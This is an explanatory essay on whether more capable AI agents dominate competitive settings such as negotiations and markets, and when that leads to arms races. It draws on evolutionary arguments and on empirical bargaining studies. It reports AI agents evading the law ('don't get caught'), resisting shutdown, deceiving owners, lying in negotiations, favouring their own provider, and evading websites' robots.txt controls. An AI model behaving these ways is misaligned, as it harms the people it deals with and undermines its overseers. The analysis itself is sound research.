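# Whether more capable AI models come to dominate competitive settings, and when this leads to arms races

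## The claim and the steps it depends on

An AI agent is a trained model that acts for a person, firm or state, for example by negotiating a price, trading shares, or writing and running software. Many of the jobs that people now give agents are strategic, meaning that how well an agent does depends on what other agents do. Strategic capability is the ability to get good outcomes under those conditions, and models differ in it. The claim is that these differences compound. A more capable model gains a little more in each encounter, the gains become a larger share of the market or the population, that share funds even better models, and rivals who see this happening escalate in response. Two papers supply most of the argument, and they start from different points.

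### Natural selection and unequal agents

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, bases his version of the claim on evolutionary biology in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so they can apply to AI agents. Agents vary in goals and planning ability, developers build each version on the last, and customers adopt some agents more than others. Hendrycks argues that if the conditions hold, the only open question is how strong the selection is, which depends on how fast the systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their owners compete.

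In Hendrycks's business scenario, firms delegate more and more decisions to AI agents because they are cheaper than staff, and firms that refuse fall behind. An agent told "never break the law" has fewer options than one effectively told "don't get caught", so the second will generally do better. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

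That conclusion is about the character of AI systems more than their skill. He uses "fitness" to mean how much a system propagates. Accuracy and efficiency increase fitness, but a system can also gain it by merely appearing useful or by being inconvenient to switch off, so the most capable agent may not be the fittest.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, ask instead who gets to use the agents. They define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may result from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. Quality covers reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside tools and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service. Number matters separately because several mediocre agents can outperform one excellent agent, particularly if they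 differ from each other. Near-identical copies soon start to duplicate each other's work.

Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ in two ways from earlier technologies that some people had and others lacked. Someone who runs many agents at once is closer to directing a workforce than to holding a better tool. Agents also deal directly with each other, so a contest that used to depend on two people's choices may depend on whose agent bargains better. Sharp and colleagues also describe a loop in which a dominant firm's data improve its agents, the agents attract users, and the users generate more data. They also present the opposite case, in which cheap and widely available agents let a start-up do what once took a large staff, and they acknowledge that much of what they describe remains unmeasured.

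So Hendrycks is asking which kind of agent spreads, and Sharp and colleagues which owner pulls ahead. These can have different answers.

### Where the chain can break

The claim first assumes that the more capable agent gains more in a single encounter. In some settings it does. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) ran 999 games of alliance, conflict and persuasion among 49 language models, with one winner per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with an estimated skill of 5.64, against 3.10 for the runner-up. Other settings give different results. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiator trained by trial and error without competitors. Its match rate collapsed once it had to compete with rival agents under scarcity. A second version, trained against rivals, avoided the collapse but still earned poor payoffs, because a feature it relied on differed between training and deployment.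 In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a simulation with twelve models, competition hurt the most capable models most, and stronger models did not direct misaligned messages at weaker ones in particular.

**Payoff to share.** A model dominates when it takes most of a population, a market or its wealth, and winning alone doesn't achieve this. GPT-5.5 won a great many of Murphy's games, but no game gave it extra copies of itself. Some process has to turn high scores into a larger share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an ordinary one, in which developers and users replace agents that perform badly after release. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) builds such a process deliberately. Its agents answer arithmetic problems in a market and pass only their system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives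 before it starts work) to their offspring.

The main objection to Hendrycks is that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who accepts that AI systems meet those conditions, makes this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, written with Friederich, and for a general audience in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). He argues that dogs also meet all three conditions, yet most are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce. Developers, customers and regulators have similar control over AI models. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become safer because passengers will not board an airline they think is dangerous. The economist Tyler Cowen had made a similar objection in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), arguing that people will spread the AIs that please them and that Hendrycks had offered no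 formal model of this process.

Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. He wrote that what people choose under competition is mostly what keeps them competitive, so the distinction between breeding and natural selection matters little. That reply seems strong for capability and weaker for selfishness. A buyer under pressure wants an agent that wins, and Boudry himself says that the market weeds out unsuccessful models. But the buyer doesn't necessarily want an agent that deceives its owner, though they may fail to notice one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) supplies a model of the sort Cowen asked for, and its results depend heavily on how well people can tell which systems are aligned. Selection can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, but if people reward aligned systems with less than a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment at all.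 Boudry was still arguing his case in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, where he called Darwinian selection a proven source of selfish creatures and found it strange that the debate neglects it.

**Share to further capability.** The data loop that Sharp and colleagues describe is one way a large share can lead to a better model, but imitation works against it. In Hendrycks's own example, Google's Chrome took users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome. This copying spread Chrome's design further but removed part of Google's technical advantage. Similarly, one type of agent could approach fixation, the point at which it makes up the whole population, while the firm that invented it loses its lead.

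The last step is **how rivals respond** when they fall behind. They may spend more, but they may also buy the leader's product, leave the market or agree on limits. Rivals act on what they believe, so two states convinced that the better model wins wars may race even if it doesn't. The first three steps could also hold without leading to a race.

### Payoffs, games and ratings

A payoff table lists what each side gets for every combination of choices. The most studied one is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the agent on the left.

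| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores more by defecting whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side defects. Two agents who both see this will defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by cooperating. Skill doesn't help much here, because even the best player can get at most 1 in a single round against a defector.

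Repetition changes the sums. Let $w$ be the probability that another round follows the present one, and suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Steady cooperation is worth $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = 3/(1-w)$. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or $5 + w/(1-w)$. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{3}{1-w} \ge 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad w \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

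An expected length of two rounds is therefore enough to sustain cooperation, provided neither side knows which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. The threat of losing the other side's cooperation only deters a side that benefits from it. Hendrycks makes this point about AIs, which he expects to reciprocate with humans only as long as humans have something to offer them.

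The prisoner's dilemma is a general-sum game because the players' combined payoff varies with the outcome, from 6 to 5 to 2. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Bargaining has elements of both. If a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 100, a trade creates a surplus of 60. Dividing the 60 is zero-sum, but reaching a deal is not, and an agent that bargains so hard that the other walks away earns nothing. A more capable agent can therefore gain at the other party's expense, by taking more of the surplus, or without harming the other party, by finding deals that a weaker agent would miss.

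For comparing players over many games, the usual tool is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has $R_B$, A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's chance to about 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 91%. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. Murphy used a related method, the Plackett-Luce model, which handles games with more than two players.

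Ratings like these leave out much that matters for the claim. They track how often a player wins but not how much it wins. They are relative, so adding 300 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. They also rank all players on a single scale. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C about 76% of the time. It can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Results can also depend on who the other players are. Murphy's models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own provider than one from elsewhere, an advantage unrelated to how well the finalist played.

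### What people call an arms race

The phrase covers at least three processes, and arguments about AI slide between them.

Dominance sometimes means displacement, in which one type drives out the others, as Chrome drove out Internet Explorer. Hendrycks fears this could happen to humanity, which would become a "displaced, second-class species". Displacement doesn't require escalation, since a better product can take over a market while its competitors carry on as before.

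Biologists more often use "arms race" to mean that all sides improve and none gets ahead. Predators evolve claws, for example, and prey evolve shells. Hendrycks notes that such races waste resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. In Elo terms, everyone plays better but the ratings don't change. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a current arms race between websites and the developers of agents that browse them. Sites used to recognise automated visitors by their network addresses and inhuman request rates, and asked them to stay out through a file called robots.txt, which most of them obeyed. Early AI agents ignored the file and disguised these signals. Newer ones operate an ordinary browser, often one the user has already logged into, and sites respond with more checks and with lawsuits. Developers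 soon find a way round each defence. Pattison and colleagues write that the two sides' fortunes "ebb and flow" while the contest destroys value.

The third process is spending out of fear. Hendrycks treats a military AI race as a collective action problem, in which individually reasonable choices produce a result nobody wants. In his example, commanders at war see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, and a 100% chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. Each side may then accept the 10% risk. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with restraint as "cooperate" and building up as "defect", but only if the payoffs are ordered as they are in that game. Formal models of races differ mainly over when this condition holds.

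In the strict sense, each side in an arms race raises its effort because the other did. Fear is one common motive. When neither side gains, the race looks from outside like parallel improvement. Displacement is different from an arms race and can end one.

### A growing lead and a continuing race

The fourth step is in tension with the first three, which describe a leader pulling ahead, because it requires rivals who still think competing is worthwhile. Hendrycks's paper describes both situations. It opens with a story, which he considers highly improbable, in which one well-meaning laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price, leaving others little reason to build their own. There is no race in that story and almost no selection, because selection needs variety and one type of AI has taken nearly the whole market. His darker story requires many developers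 who stay close enough to copy and threaten one another.

Under the Elo formula, a player 100 points behind wins about 36% of the time, and improving by 50 points raises that to 43%. For a player 800 points behind, the same improvement raises the chance of winning from 1.0% to 1.3%. If competitors try harder when effort improves their chances more, a wide gap should discourage the follower and a narrow one should keep both sides spending. But a state that believes it will lose everything by coming second may still spend heavily to gain 0.3 percentage points.

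## What a stronger model gains in a negotiation

Economists call the seller's minimum of 40 and the buyer's maximum of 100 in the earlier example reservation prices. Each depends on what that side can do if the talks fail. If the buyer finds a similar item elsewhere for 80, the buyer's reservation price falls from 100 to 80 and the surplus falls from 60 to 40.

Any price between the reservation prices leaves both sides better off than no deal, so there are many ways to divide the surplus. The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to pick one in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. At a price $p$ the seller gains $p-40$ and the buyer gains $100-p$, so the solution maximises

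$$(p-40)(100-p).$$

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at $p=70$, where each side gains 30. Researchers use this price as a benchmark of fair division. If the seller's agent gets a price of 90, the seller gains 20 more than at the benchmark and the buyer gains 20 less.

A negotiation can also change the size of the surplus. Suppose the seller could also deliver the item, and delivery would cost the seller 5 and be worth 25 to the buyer. Including delivery raises the surplus from 60 to 80. At a price of 85, each side gains 40, which is more than either gained at 70 without delivery. At a price of 100, the seller gains 55 and the buyer 25. That deal is still more efficient than the sale at 70 without delivery, because it realises more of the possible surplus, but it leaves the buyer 5 worse off. It is therefore not a Pareto improvement, which economists define as a change that makes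 somebody better off and nobody worse off. An agent can enlarge the surplus and still leave the other side worse off than a mediocre agent would have.

### Haggling over a price

When a buyer and seller negotiate only over price, dividing the surplus is zero-sum. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate prices for real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

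Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how a capability gap affected prices in 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 14.13% less than DeepSeek-R1 received when selling to a copy of itself. Alibaba's two small Qwen models received 7% to 8% less. Weak models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more. Because sellers had to cover the wholesale cost, the weak sellers lost a larger percentage of their profit than of the price. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. The choice of buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while the choice of seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

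Among six Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger ones also generally got better prices, both as buyers and as sellers. But profit also depends on closing deals. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 got slightly worse prices but made the most profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

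Unlike those products, the goods in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) were actually sold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of 100 dollars. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers became instructions for each person's agent. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

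Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every employee had Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees did not know how the copies differed or which copy would determine what was actually exchanged.

In the mixed markets, people closed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus negotiated for them than when Haiku did. From the 161 items that sold in more than one market, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each effect is roughly an eighth of the mean. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Items were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered them, though this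 difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The extra deals could be trades that a weaker agent would have missed, or trades that Haiku users would otherwise have made. There is some reason to suspect the second, because giving everyone the better model did not obviously produce more trade. Of the 782 deals across the four markets, 186 were in the all-Opus market that decided the real exchange, and the other three markets averaged 199.

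The two price effects also nearly cancel, so if a buyer and a seller both move from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents. Each still has a reason to upgrade whatever the other does.

Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, a gentler setting than most markets, and both models came from that company. Anthropic notes that it did not randomise who traded with whom. If Opus was better at finding good trades, the price estimates overstate its skill at bargaining. Nobody could spend their gains on a better agent for a second round, so the experiment could not show whether an early advantage grows.

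### When the surplus can grow

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more capable agents enlarge the surplus or take more of it. The study ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models, in which agents divided a set of items, settled the terms of a treaty, or jointly decided which projects to fund. As capability rose, the agents together realised more of the available surplus, and the stronger agents also took more from the weaker ones. Play changes from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that picking a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, which is the problem the buyer had in the delivery example.

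Calling an agent exploitative requires a standard of fairness. The Princeton senior thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) uses the Nash bargaining solution for the item and treaty games. For the game about funding shared projects, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay according to how much they benefit. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, while agents in the funding game mostly had trouble coordinating when money was scarce. Zhang and colleagues, however, identify treaty bargaining as the game that stays most stable when agents differ in capability. The two accounts do not fit together well, so the ranking of the games is less certain than the general pattern.

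Even the general pattern weakens under strong competition, where more capability no longer brought steady improvement, according to a second version of Zhang and colleagues' abstract. The thesis has only preliminary results for more than two agents. They suggest that a capable agent can keep its advantage, and sometimes extend it, through coalitions and focal points (options that everyone expects everyone else to settle on).

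Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues measure capability with ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The blog post *What is LMArena actually measuring* raises the possibility that these ratings reward persuasiveness more than intelligence. If so, the finding would be partly circular, because it would use persuasiveness to predict success at persuading.

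Liang and Xu (2026) separate the two effects more cleanly in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their experiment, a buyer orders a quantity of goods from a supplier for a total payment. The quantity determines the surplus, and the payment only determines how the two sides split it. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and a deal is worth less to both of them with each further round. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in three tiers of capability. The table gives the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

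| Tier | Possible surplus realised | The same after the cost of delay | Rounds to agree | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Stronger models found better quantities and almost never signed a contract that lost money. They also took longer, and the flagships did no better than the baseline models once there was a penalty for delay. Liang and Xu's claim that capability creates value holds as long as that penalty is small.

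They also say that capability has little to do with how the surplus is divided. The model's tier accounts for 66% of the variation in efficiency that their experimental factors explain, but only 8% of the explained variation in the division. This comparison is limited evidence for the claim because both sides were the same model, so there was no capability gap that could affect the split. All the factors together also explain only 7% of the total variation in efficiency and 15% in the division.

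Liang and Xu tested a capability gap between two models from the same company, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, and found that the more capable model took more. As the seller, GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the surplus and made a profit of $931. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5-mini kept 47.7% and made $680.

Differences between companies were about as large. The next table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing of the three flagship models. Liang and Xu report every figure except the one for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2, which can be calculated from the others.

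| | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| **Gemini-3-Pro buys** | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| **Qwen3-Max buys** | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the worst seller against every buyer. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got nearly all of the gains. GPT-5.2 was the weakest buyer but a good seller. Across both roles, Gemini-3-Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.2 and then Qwen3-Max, but a firm that used agents only for purchasing would have done best with Qwen3-Max.

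Liang and Xu's results show that models of similar general standing can differ widely in strategic capability, and that a model may be strong in one role and weak in the other. Liang and Xu also conclude that a provider's bargaining profile can override capability, but their experiment doesn't support that broader claim. Across companies they paired only flagships with flagships, so no weaker model beat a stronger one from another company.

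The owner's settings had a larger effect than the model's tier or provider. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience, which set how much value a deal lost with every round, and told both sides both numbers. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% when it was the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was, a difference of about 40 points, compared with 17 for the capability gap. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices that aggressive sellers asked. This may be because patience changed the payoffs and both sides knew it, while "negotiate hard" only changed an agent's manner.

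### How stronger models get better deals

Part of a stronger model's advantage is that it makes fewer mistakes. In the consumer market studied by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, the smaller of the two weak Qwen models exceeded its user's budget in 11.76% of cases, while the stronger models did so in less than 3%. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. In the supply-chain study, nearly all the contracts that lost money involved the two oldest models, neither of which reasons before answering. An owner could prevent many of these losses without a better model by having ordinary software check the budget or profit before the agent agrees to a deal.

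Other gains come from opening high and holding out. Gemini-3-Pro's first offers would have given it 82% to 92% of the surplus. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini each sold to the other, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer and got a better price.

Understanding the other side seems to matter less than one would expect. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes agents that could state what their counterpart wanted but did not use it to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and small accommodations shaped the deals more than any plan did. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), researchers gave some agents good alternatives and plenty of time, and others poor alternatives and little time. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extreme prices, and agents tended to concede more in a strong position than in a weak one, which is the reverse of what a good negotiator would do.

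More reasoning does not reliably fix this. Zhang and colleagues found that letting models use more reasoning tokens, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, did not reliably improve results. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement sooner, but the split did not change. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) claims more broadly that improving models' general capabilities is not enough to produce rational and fair outcomes in negotiation.

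Additional software can help more, at least for weaker models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests models on negotiation exercises from business-school courses, with and without a program that tracks the state of the talks and plans each round. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, the program raised the share of the possible surplus they created from 85.4% to 96.2% for xAI's Grok-3 and from 80.0% to 90.3% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5 rose only from 96.0% to 97.0%. Anyone who adds the right software can therefore close some of the gap between an ordinary model and a leading one.

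Zhu, Cui and colleagues also put GPT-5 against MBA students who had just finished a negotiation course. When they bargained over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In a job negotiation over several terms, a kind of problem the students had received extra coaching on, the students took 53.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. With only 68 and 40 negotiations, and students from a single school, these results can't settle who bargains better, but a trained person could no longer be expected to win. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), older models had already matched people in a game with several players, realising 62% of the surplus to the humans' 59%, although GPT-4o in particular played quite differently from people.

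Dishonesty also appears to help a little. In matches between models, Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that the model that lied more tended to take a larger share, while the one with the better reputation tended to take a smaller one. Both effects were just under two percentage points for a typical difference between models. These measures are rough because other models did most of the judging of lies and reputation. The negotiations were also one-off, so the experiments don't capture the harm a bad reputation can do to a seller who will meet the same buyer again.

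### Why the losing side may not switch

There is good evidence that a more capable model gets better terms in a single negotiation when the models come from one company and the issue is mainly price. The evidence is less consistent across companies, and a model's role or its owner's settings can matter more than its general ability. An advantage can spread through purchases only if customers can tell which agents serve them badly and then drop them.

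In Project Deal, participants gave deals made by Opus and Haiku almost the same average fairness rating. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly. Anthropic then asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in all four markets, a comparison ordinary customers can't make. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

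Anthropic takes this to mean that people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for that, though it may be true. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Some people may also have noticed but not cared, since an extra three dollars may not matter much to someone whose agent found the bicycle they wanted.

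Outside an experiment, the difference is harder to see because a buyer doesn't learn what another agent would have paid, and prices vary for many reasons besides the agent. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) matched ten models against each other in five games and found that the number of pairs it could distinguish levelled off at around 150 repetitions of the same game under the same rules. Someone who sells a few second-hand things a year will never collect that much evidence.

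A large retailer could collect enough results in a day to compare several models. Retailers and other firms that negotiate constantly can also change supplier based on those results, so they should move to stronger models much faster than households do. Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that the seller's choice of model matters most, which gives merchants another reason to choose carefully. The researchers warn of consumers who bargain with a small model on their phone against a merchant's large one. Losing 2% on each purchase is hard to notice, and consumers who don't notice have no reason to upgrade, so they keep using the weaker model and the merchant continues to gain from it.

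Leaving the choice to another agent may not help. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds delegating tasks to either of two other agents, one of which was better. They tended to settle on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard statistical rule, which keeps trying the less familiar option until the evidence is clear, usually found the better one.

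Pattison and colleagues discuss two remedies that others have proposed. One is a baseline service that gives everyone a competent agent. The other is a system of credentials, so that people's agents deal only with agents of similar capability. They don't expect either to be easy. They also note that agents could reduce an existing inequality, the power of online platforms over their users, and they leave open whether inequality between people's agents would be worse.

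## When the stronger model does not win

In most of the negotiations described so far, the more capable model got better terms. In other settings, it gains little or nothing from being more capable. The game may be so simple that a cheap model plays it as well as anyone can. The stronger model's extra winnings may not cover its extra cost. Or there may be no single ranking by strength, so an agent that beats most rivals still reliably loses to one.

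### Games that cheap models already play well

In a Vickrey auction, each bidder makes one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 60 to an agent. It can do no better than to bid 60, whatever the others bid. Bidding 70 instead changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and the agent then pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 50 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and the agent then misses a profitable purchase. A more capable model therefore cannot bid better than a weaker model that follows this rule.

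The Vickrey auction is one of the five games in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. The study tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from IBM (Granite), Mistral, Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). They had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Every pair played a single round of each game 300 times. The table gives the average scores of six of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

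| Model | Chicken | Colonel Blotto | Cournot | Stag Hunt | Vickrey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3B | 87.5 | 50.6 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 8B | 69.6 | 50.5 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Granite 30B | 87.3 | 50.4 | 13.2 | 72.9 | 69.4 |
| Llama 8B | 77.1 | 49.8 | 40.4 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 35B | 83.7 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 70B | 69.9 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |

Granite 3B, which always bid its true value, scored highest in the auction, though its lead over Llama 70B and Granite 8B was within the margin of error.

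Colonel Blotto probably leaves more room for skill than the models' scores suggest. Two players each divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force on each field wins it. All ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6 because they all spread their forces about evenly. The researchers call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its play, but in most versions of the game it isn't one. With five fields and 100 soldiers, a player who abandons one field and sends 25 soldiers to each of the others beats an even split of 20 on four fields out of five. A model that noticed the others were splitting evenly could have won easily.

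In Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and the worst result for both comes when both dare. Granite 3B and Granite 30B never dared and had the two highest scores, which were too close to rank. Granite 8B dared in 96% of rounds and scored much lower. The three models belong to one family, so the gap seems to reflect how each tends to play more than model size. The gap also depends on the opponents. Daring scored badly because enough of the other models dared too, but it would have been the best choice against opponents that always swerved.

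Model size mattered most in Cournot competition, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Llama 70B clearly won, and the correlation between size and score was 0.66. The two firms earn the most in total if both hold back, but a firm that produces a lot while its rival holds back takes most of the profit. The Llama and Qwen models produced aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back. This probably explains why Llama 8B scored three times as much as Granite 30B.

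Across all five games, the correlation between model size and score was only 0.37. With ten models, this is weak evidence either way, and size is a poor measure of capability when models come from different companies and years. The researchers also tested no frontier models, so all ten may have been too weak for the differences between them to matter.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested a somewhat wider range of models, from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on 22 games of bluffing, bargaining, trading and secret roles. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o led overall, and the smallest models trailed. Yet the 1.7-billion-parameter model, last overall, came first in three games. In one of them, the Minority Game, players win by choosing the less popular option, so a model may benefit just from being different. Each model played only 54 rounds of most games, so the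 rankings in any one game are uncertain.

The pattern across groups of games is more reliable. In games with secret roles, models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In economic games, the correlation was −0.05. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because He and colleagues' ratings count whoever ends with more as the winner. In bargaining, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. Each of those deals counted as a loss, even though an agent gains by accepting a smaller share instead of getting nothing.

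More complicated games seem to favour stronger models. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) had agents run a small economy, trading resources, turning them into other goods and bidding for assets that produced returns later. When one model played every seat, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview earned the most and GPT-4o-mini earned far less. Stronger models also generally did well in mixed games, though there were only 20 of these. However, GLM-4.7, a recent model, did poorly. The agents sometimes overpriced the currency they needed for bidding, so a better model could still improve on their play.

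### When winning costs too much

A stronger model can score more and still be the worse choice, because it costs more to run. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* combines the two in one measure,

$$g = \frac{v + \lambda(1-c)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the agent's score and $c$ its running cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1, so that score and cheapness counted equally. On this measure larger models did worse, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and gain.

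That result depends heavily on $\lambda$. In Cournot competition, Llama 70B scored 0.489 at a cost of 0.175, while Llama 8B scored 0.404 at a cost of 0.009. With $\lambda=1$, the smaller model comes out ahead by 0.698 to 0.657. The two are level when

$$0.489 - 0.175\lambda = 0.404 - 0.009\lambda,$$

which gives $\lambda \approx 0.51$. Anyone who cares about cost less than about half as much as about the score should choose the larger model.

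The cost of running a model should matter less when more money is at stake. A 2% lower price saves 40 cents on a $20 purchase and $20,000 on a $1 million contract, though running the agent may cost about the same either way. Cost is therefore a good reason to use a cheap model for small, frequent transactions, but not for large ones.

An owner can also pay for better results by having the same model work longer. Suppose one side makes $n$ independent attempts at a task and enters its best, and the other side does the same with $m$ attempts. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first side wins with probability $n/(n+m)$. Its Elo lead is $400\log_{10}(n/m)$, or 400 points for ten times as many attempts. A side has a 67% chance of winning with twice as many attempts as its rival, 80% with four times as many, and 89% with eight times as many. Each doubling costs more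 than the last and improves the chance of winning by less. If the rival also doubles its attempts, the odds return to what they were before, and both sides spend more.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used this as a yardstick for four AI agents working on 14 open-ended problems, such as making software run faster. Several agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would have, presumably because they could build on earlier work. By the time they approached 100 million tokens, all four were improving more slowly than independent attempts would have. On one problem, three separate sessions beat a single long one by 264 Elo points for the same total number of tokens, so organising the work well can make up for having fewer tokens. These tasks had no opponent who could react, and returns to effort may differ in a negotiation or a market.

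### Ratings that hide a cycle

Suppose that agent A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each agent wins half its games overall, so all three have the same Elo rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance in every match. But someone who knew the opponent in advance could win 90% of the time by picking the right agent, even though the ratings imply that the choice makes no difference.

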